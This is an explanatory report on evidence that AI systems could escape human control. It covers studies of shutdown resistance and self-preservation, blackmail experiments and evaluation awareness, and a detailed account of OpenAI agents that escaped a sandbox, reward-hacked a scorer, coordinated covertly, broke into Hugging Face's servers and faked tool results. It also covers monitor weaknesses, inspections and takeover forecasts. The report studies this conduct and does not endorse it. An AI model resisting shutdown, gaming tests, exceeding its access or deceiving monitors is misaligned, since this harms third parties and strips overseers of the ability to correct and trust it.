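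Agents resisted in 69% of cases where they had to give up access or computing power, more than for any other kind of decision. Of the nine kinds tested, this is the closest to the device scenario, where people would be trying to get their machines back. The figure comes from few situations, though, because the 142 scenarios are variations on 46 basic ones spread across all nine kinds. Most scenarios also deliberately put the agent under pressure, for example by making permanent deletion the consequence. When the experimenters replaced deletion with a restriction, agents blocked the outcome in 12% of cases, down from 24%.

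Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of the 15 models in this test, yet in *ShutdownMod* it ignored at most about 1% of the requests that could be checked. Both results can be correct because *ShutdownMod* gave the model a direct order, while this test let it partly decide its own future. No single number therefore describes how much a model resists control. The results also suggest that people who want an AI system to stop would do better to order it to stop than to ask it to arrange its own shutdown.

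The most widely discussed goal-conflict experiment is from June 2025. As *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes it, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed either that the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal or that somebody intended to replace the model. Some models acted against the company, and a few of their methods were as extreme as blackmail. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it entirely.

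The scenario was artificial. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed the experiment, object that harmful action was the only way for the models to keep their goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given. The models also sometimes cited the company's interests rather than their own to justify their actions.

Evidence is mixed on whether threatening to delete or terminate a model makes it misbehave more. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, a threat of deletion made Gemini 3 Pro more likely to scheme, or covertly pursue an unwanted goal. But in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often models took forbidden shortcuts. The studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so it is hard to know whether the threat or the setup explains the differing results.

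### What evaluation awareness does to these results

Models can increasingly recognise that they may be in a test. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can greatly affect how they behave. In Lynch and colleagues' blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The model wasn't assigned to either belief at random, so something else about those samples may explain part of the gap.

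A model that knows it is being tested may look safer than it is, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it might also behave worse because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In tests of ability, this awareness mostly leads to underestimates, because a model may refuse or hold back, as some did in RepliBench, but can't fake an ability it lacks.

Researchers have tried to measure directly whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing so that it talked less about being tested, the model misbehaved more in some cases. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little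 effect on what they did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews further experiments, in which the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the times models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise a test. One outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

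Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, introduced in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so the lower rate may not show how the model behaves outside tests.

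*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a second measure, which gives a much lower figure. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during its own audits and found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model both treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The two figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway.

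The difference between them strongly affects how to interpret the sandbox result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios, but never when it thinks it is in a test. If it thinks it is in a test in 43% of scenarios, it misbehaves in about 5% of the rest. If it thinks so in 96% of scenarios, it misbehaves in about 78% of the rest. Neither 5% nor 78% is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the figures come from different tests and nobody knows whether awareness makes the model behave perfectly.

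The same reasoning shows how much of the improvement could come from the model recognising tests. Even if Mythos 5 had never recognised a test, awareness in 43% of scenarios would have lowered the rate only from 39% to about 22%, so most of the drop to 3.1% would have to be real. With awareness in 96% of scenarios, the rate would have fallen below 2% without any change in how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often the model recognises a test but not how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction. That seems fair, because knowing the effect on behaviour would settle how much of the improvement is real.

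Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise a shutdown test as a test when it was based on a real developer's session. The non-compliance rate on those sessions was 1.4%, between the rates on the two more artificial sets of tasks. This is mildly reassuring, since a large hidden tendency to disobey should have produced a higher rate where the test was harder to spot. But other AI systems or people judging a transcript may not notice the same clues as the model taking the test.

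A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also be wrong. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions being in a simulation.

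### Grading the evidence

In the most systematic assessment of such experiments, Uuk and colleagues selected 19 studies and looked for evidence of eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on construct validity (whether a test measures the property in question), content validity (whether it covers all of the property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). They settled disagreements by majority vote.

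A study with good marks on most of these counts as making a property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the result was negative. Middling marks make it "weakly" one or the other. A single failing mark makes the study "speculative". The reviewers then combined the studies for each property, and checked how the verdicts would change if they had marked more strictly or more generously:

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter marking | More generous marking |
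|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
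| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour afterwards. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested.

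Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability, so even a near-certain danger would be rated "speculative" if every study of it were badly designed. They also decline to combine the eight properties into one estimate, because nobody knows how the properties work together or whether all eight would be enough.

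The reviewers gave priority to influential work, and null results attract less attention, so their selection probably favoured striking results. They point out that this gives their modest conclusion more weight, because even studies tilted towards alarming findings did not support a stronger one.

The review appeared in 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025, and several of its verdicts now look out of date. The clearest case is autonomous replication, which it rated "speculative" because the two studies it considered disagreed. RepliBench, the study that counted against replication, had itself reported rapid improvement. Palisade's and Anthropic's tests both found models that could complete the whole sequence. If these tests earned the same middling marks as the earlier work, there would be three studies for and one against, and the review's rules would raise the verdict to "weakly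 plausible".

It should probably go no higher for now. In both new tests, researchers told the models to spread and gave them targets they could get into. A frontier model would also first have to get its weights off its developer's servers, while an open model can skip this step because anyone can download it. RepliBench found in 2025 that models were weak at this step. A network intrusion test like Zero Energy had a different goal, so it doesn't show how well models would do at this step now.

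The verdict on situational awareness is also doubtful. Even in the review, it was the only property for which a positive or negative verdict depended on how strictly the reviewers marked. The newer results for Mythos 5.2 make it hard to argue that frontier models can't tell when they may be in a test. But the reviewers also counted accurate knowledge of the model's own workings as part of situational awareness, and the newer results provide little evidence about that.

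The newer studies of self-preservation mainly improve the quality of the evidence. The review had only two studies to draw on, both built around artificial crises. *SurvAIval* and *ShutdownMod* cover many more situations, some taken from real work. They support the more specific conclusion that most current models obey a clear and verifiable order to stop nearly every time, but some resist much more often when they have to decide about themselves.

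No study in the review received the top mark for external validity. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since nobody can responsibly release a self-copying model onto the internet to see how far it spreads. If so, a low grade for evidence on replication would partly reflect the limits of safe experiments, and the grade could stay low even after models can replicate.

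## Incidents and inspections involving real AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Unlike in the controlled tests, nobody had told the agents to attack this target, and its staff fought back. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so it is the closest thing yet to real evidence about how an AI could take over many devices.

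OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

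### An evaluation with fewer safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that customers' agents have. OpenAI had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these evaluations.

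The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet and could only install software from a package store inside OpenAI's network. But the store could reach the internet to fetch packages, and all the agents shared it. A flaw in the store could therefore give them internet access, and even without a flaw, they could use it to leave each other notes.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version already on sale.

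### From a message board to another company's servers

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow an attack. On the evening of 8 July, one agent noticed traces of the others in the package store and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

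The agents could have passed their tasks on the first night. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything, and OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next days looking for ways to fool that check.

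One agent with a large remaining budget directed much of this work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. This seems to fit Bostrom's point that the survival of one copy may matter little to a system made of many copies.

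The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrative access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

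According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with its public models or datasets. When its staff tried to use frontier AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they switched to an open model on their own hardware. The attacking agents had their filters off and did not face this obstacle, which complicates the argument that defenders can rely on having AI too.

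When OpenAI (2026) first announced the incident on 21 July, it described agents trying to steal the answers to a test. In an outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, since many already had the flag and knew their task was impossible. In both accounts, the agents' aim was to cheat.

Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Some models in *ShutdownMod* made a similar mistake when they obeyed fake requests to stop. A few agents on the board refused to take part, and some took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private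 data.

### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

The July attack had a long history inside OpenAI. These are the main events in the company's own timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet. An internal team sees some of this activity at about this time. |
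| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a message board that agents are using. They advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store. Responders find that agents have administrator control of it and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt store. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
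| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that finds the cause. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack. |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet responders had found a board on 27 June, and another team had seen one a month earlier. The company had the information it needed, but it hadn't reached the people who decided whether to resume.

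In early July, OpenAI replaced the package store, which wiped the old messages, and blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator control. Agents still got back onto the internet less than two days after the new store went online. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed, so the model may already have learned to look for such channels. Cleaning a machine would not remove that learning, because it is stored in the model's weights.

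Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from separate activity, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection if the agents had not attacked its network, though Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package store.

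An alert exposed the agents eleven days after they returned to the internet. OpenAI then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation. In that time, agents gained full control of the machine running their sandbox and created a new administrator account.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitor after the break-in and had improved it with the incident in mind. The June alert had also worked, but the people who received it let the evaluation continue.

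### Quarantine of the model

On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages, and at first blocked all outbound network access for this kind of research. By 23 July, the company had stopped all work with that family of research models and locked down the weights.

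Two days later OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had found only after the first sweep. To stop a model, a company needs to know everywhere it is running, and OpenAI did not know this at first.

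OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants to eventually automate such shutdowns.

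OpenAI's technical report does not say whether any weights left the company. This is a serious gap, because securing the weights would achieve little if a copy were already elsewhere. The attack did not require a copy, because the agents controlled Hugging Face's machines by sending commands.

The technical report also describes no case in which responders tried to end a run and failed. Responders ended the programs directly, and the report does not record whether anyone first told the agents to stop, as researchers do in shutdown tests.

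### Which means of human direction failed

Of the four means of human direction, instructions clearly failed. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. They broke this rule and spent days trying to hide it, which shows that they understood it.

OpenAI kept the power to change the system, though it used that power badly at first. With the July repairs, it tried to change the software around the model, and agents soon found other routes. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that agents could have stopped the company from retraining the model. But training had helped to create the behaviour, so more training would help only if OpenAI knew what to correct.

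Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, and the attack never regained its former size. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the agents, but don't know which. The agents seem not to have expected it.

Ending a program doesn't undo everything it has done. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store, and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore had to find and cancel whatever access the earlier agents had obtained, as well as end the agents themselves.

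The barrier meant to keep the agents off the internet failed, but deliberately disconnecting them worked. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some of which noted that their credentials had stopped working. OpenAI controlled the hardware that all the agents ran on, so it could have switched the machines off as a last resort.

People were therefore far from losing control entirely. The incident meets the European Commission's definition of loss of control, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models. It does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI regained control without anything near extreme difficulty or expense.

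The incident is weaker evidence on whether a system could keep control of devices for long. OpenAI kept launching new agents with large budgets, so the group never had to find hardware or pay for computing. A system on its own would have to do both while its victims tried to remove it. But the agents took over machines at a well-run technology company without human help, and they regained internet access soon after a repair.

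### How training and the task produced the attack

OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking had started in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

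The impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to cheat. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had a larger reasoning budget. An agent that could give up and report a broken task might never have looked for help.

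OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training for teamwork. It trains models to divide work through an official tool, and some had learned to improvise when the tool was unavailable. In a few training cases, an agent left itself a note, and other agents learned that they could reply.

Agents adopting goals matters most for the scenario in which an AI takes over many devices. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This is a modest form of instrumental convergence, and it happened in real systems rather than in a test designed to look for it.

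Still, the agents did not seem to want the machines for themselves. The main coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its ExploitGym target, and it appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection. The agents took over dozens of machines just to pass a test, and that goal gave them little reason to keep machines that didn't help.

No one outside OpenAI has published a check of its account of the training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, because that question was outside the scope they had agreed with the company. Their evidence on the impossible tasks does support OpenAI's account, and they cite an even higher estimate from ExploitGym's developers, who think 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked through the intended flaw.

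### Warning shot, ordinary training or negligence

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and says it shows that capable agents can get around technical barriers and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It argues that everyone needs better safeguards because other companies' models will soon have similar abilities.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, holds that the agents did what their training had taught them to do. OpenAI's findings largely support him. The company deliberately rewarded persistence and teamwork, and accidentally rewarded some cheating. Misra's view explains the agents' behavior without assuming that they rebelled or had a hidden plan.

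Misra's explanation makes the incident less mysterious but not much less worrying. Even if training led the agents to do this, their instructions forbade it, and some of the agents wrote that it was wrong. If ordinary training can produce a system that understands a limit and works around it, the first premise of the argument for the device scenario doesn't require anything more unusual.

The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade accuses OpenAI of negligence, and the timeline strongly supports this charge. Staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, let a suspicious evaluation continue in June, and restarted similar evaluations in July within two days of finding that agents had taken control of a shared system.

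OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its filters, because they would have stopped it from measuring what the models could do. That reason does not apply to the monitor, because reading the agents' reasoning would not have limited their performance. OpenAI found afterwards that its monitors were very effective at flagging the activity. It also found that the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

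The main defence against the charge is that the agents used previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had tested. This defence is stronger for the first breach of the sandbox than for the weeks that followed.

Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion, and outside investigators read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, so the basic facts do not depend on OpenAI's account. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins describes OpenAI's July announcement as publicity first and an admission second. OpenAI does have a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful.

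OpenAI could have been negligent even if it is right about the warning. The practical disagreement is about how easily the incident could happen again. If poor supervision was the main cause, a careful company could prevent a repeat with existing methods. But the same abilities will reach other organisations, and the history of slow repairs after worms and botnets suggests that many of them will not be careful.

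### Other companies and the California lawsuit

Anthropic and Google have also disclosed incidents with their models. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during AISI's evaluation, it often reasoned that they were simulated. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company, and one of them described its actions as an attack on a third party. Better evidence about what is real might help with failures like Mythos 5's, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

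A count of such disclosures can't show which company has the safest agents, because a company that watches its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the complaint, the state calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

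According to the complaint, OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The attorney general also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). This claim is close to Guerrero-Saade's, and the June alert will presumably be important evidence for it.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. Hutchins noted that hacking law generally concerns people who knowingly break into a system, so it is hard to apply when a company's agents break in without being told to. A public nuisance claim may avoid that difficulty.

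The complaint also cites OpenAI's later disclosure, in October, that agents working inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of them later denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This incident involved fewer machines than the July attack, but in one respect it is closer to a loss of control, because people rely on monitoring to know when to step in.

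### METR's inspections of AI companies

Inspectors try to find out before an incident whether safeguards would fail. The *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment METR published in May 2026, examined agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and whether such a deployment would survive an investigation.

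The same questions help explain the July attack. The agents had the means, since they could find new flaws and chain them together. They had the opportunity, since they worked in large numbers with little supervision. Their motive was to pass a test, which was enough to make them start an intrusion but gave them no obvious reason to keep running indefinitely.

The agents' activity continued after the investigations of 27 June and 5 July, but ended after the one that began on 19 July. In that last investigation, the responders connected what they found to a serious attack, then stopped the evaluations, cut the network and removed the access that agents had built up. The agents' skill at hiding had little to do with the different outcome.

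OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, but did not know what they were doing. Strictly speaking, then, the attack did not begin as a rogue deployment, and a search for unauthorised copies of a model would have missed it. Inspectors also need to look at authorised agents, which are far more numerous.

Timing also limits what inspections can find. OpenAI began the reinforcement learning that produced the main model in May or June, after METR had finished looking at agents from February and March, so even a perfect inspection in March could not have examined the resulting behaviour. To keep up, inspections would have to continue while companies train new models, including models they never plan to sell.

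In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

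This offers only limited reassurance. If a model is judged safe because it can't do enough damage, that judgment doesn't carry over to a more capable model. The rapid gains on AISI's simulated networks show how soon it can become outdated. Other abilities may improve more slowly, but this kind of assessment still needs to be redone for each new model.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving inspectors access to confidential material, because readers of the public version could not have reached that judgement.

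### What inspectors can and cannot see

Wijk and colleagues substantially revised the report on their investigation at OpenAI after gaining access to more evidence. They first planned to spend two days on site and worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

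To check that they had enough transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good test because it doesn't rely only on the company's assurance that the data are complete. But it doesn't cover agents that never posted on the board, including any that acted alone.

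No team could read that much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also could not rule out deliberate deception. Until their third visit, the investigators mistook the name of the main coordinating agent for the name of a project phase.

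The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, an agent had faked tool results, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but more careful fakes would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the statement and the transcripts concern different runs or records. The discrepancy needs a clear explanation, because inspectors who can't trust the logs have little other evidence.

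The terms of the visit limited the investigation. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had quarantined. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and everything after 13 July, including the attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the question most relevant to concerns about a takeover.

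OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR needs good relations with the companies it inspects, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report, but they stand by their findings. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less need to maintain such relations.

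The inspectors' work was also easier than it might have been because, in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents tampered with records to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and left their reasoning where anyone could read it. A system that wanted to hide from human investigators would presumably be more careful to conceal its tampering and its reasoning. The California complaint cites research OpenAI published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

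## Forecasts and expert disagreement

Inspectors can examine only existing models, so anyone who wants to know about the next few years has to rely on forecasts. Many forecasts merge three separate questions: when AI systems will become robustly superhuman, whether such a system would take over many devices, and whether people could undo the takeover.

Paul Christiano's recent estimates are easy to confuse with one another. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *We could be 12 months away* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if AI companies don't slow down. He put the risk that AI systems take over or disempower humanity in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November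 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a third figure, a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

The one-in-three figure is only about capability. The 10% figure is about takeover and allows for companies slowing down, while the 50% figure assumes that they don't. Assuming that weaker systems couldn't take over, Christiano should expect at least a 30% chance of a takeover (10% divided by one third) if superintelligence did arrive within the year.

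### When superhuman capability might arrive

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects them to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Early in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

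Part of his evidence comes from inside AI companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer, although this measures how much they used the agents, not how much the agents helped.

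The rest of his evidence comes from mathematics, where an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't much need that, because they mostly want to know which changes make training cheaper or models smarter. A system can make a lot of progress on this by persistently trying things and connecting ideas from different fields.

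In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

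They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep producing better software without more computing power or data. In the scenario Erdil doubts, AI systems use a fixed pool of both so much more efficiently that they make, say, ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speed-up. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up is good evidence that AI is helping to build AI, but it doesn't show how far the process can go.

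Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He also rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that many people revised their timelines after METR's report, but that there were also many sceptics.

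These dates refer to different events, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Full automation presumably includes physical work, which a system doesn't need to do to control computers. Somebody could accept Erdil's 2040 date and still worry about a device takeover in the 2020s. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on such an explosion. That seems right for the device scenario. An explosion would make the danger arrive sooner, but a system that became good enough at intrusion through steady progress would be just as dangerous.

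### Amodei's warning about a botnet

In the best-known forecast of a device takeover, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would grow as AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The essay appeared in September 2026, so his forecast was for about March to September 2027.

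He observes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also notes that in the Hugging Face attack, agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. That attack did little economic damage, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't regard the attack as one company's failure.

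The weak step in the argument is the assumption that only capability needs to change. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and their main coordinator stopped pursuing machines that didn't help with it. More capable agents with the same goal might have passed the test sooner and left. Keeping a botnet running for months would require a longer-lasting goal as well as more skill. The argument is stronger when applied to damage, because a more capable swarm could do enormous harm while pursuing a trivial goal.

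Several security specialists told Sabin that they were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers the internet too varied for a single takeover and thought it would be more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally". The complaint is fair, because the phrase could mean three things, each much harder to achieve than the one before: that a swarm has compromised some devices on most networks, that it can disrupt most traffic, or that it can keep the owners out.

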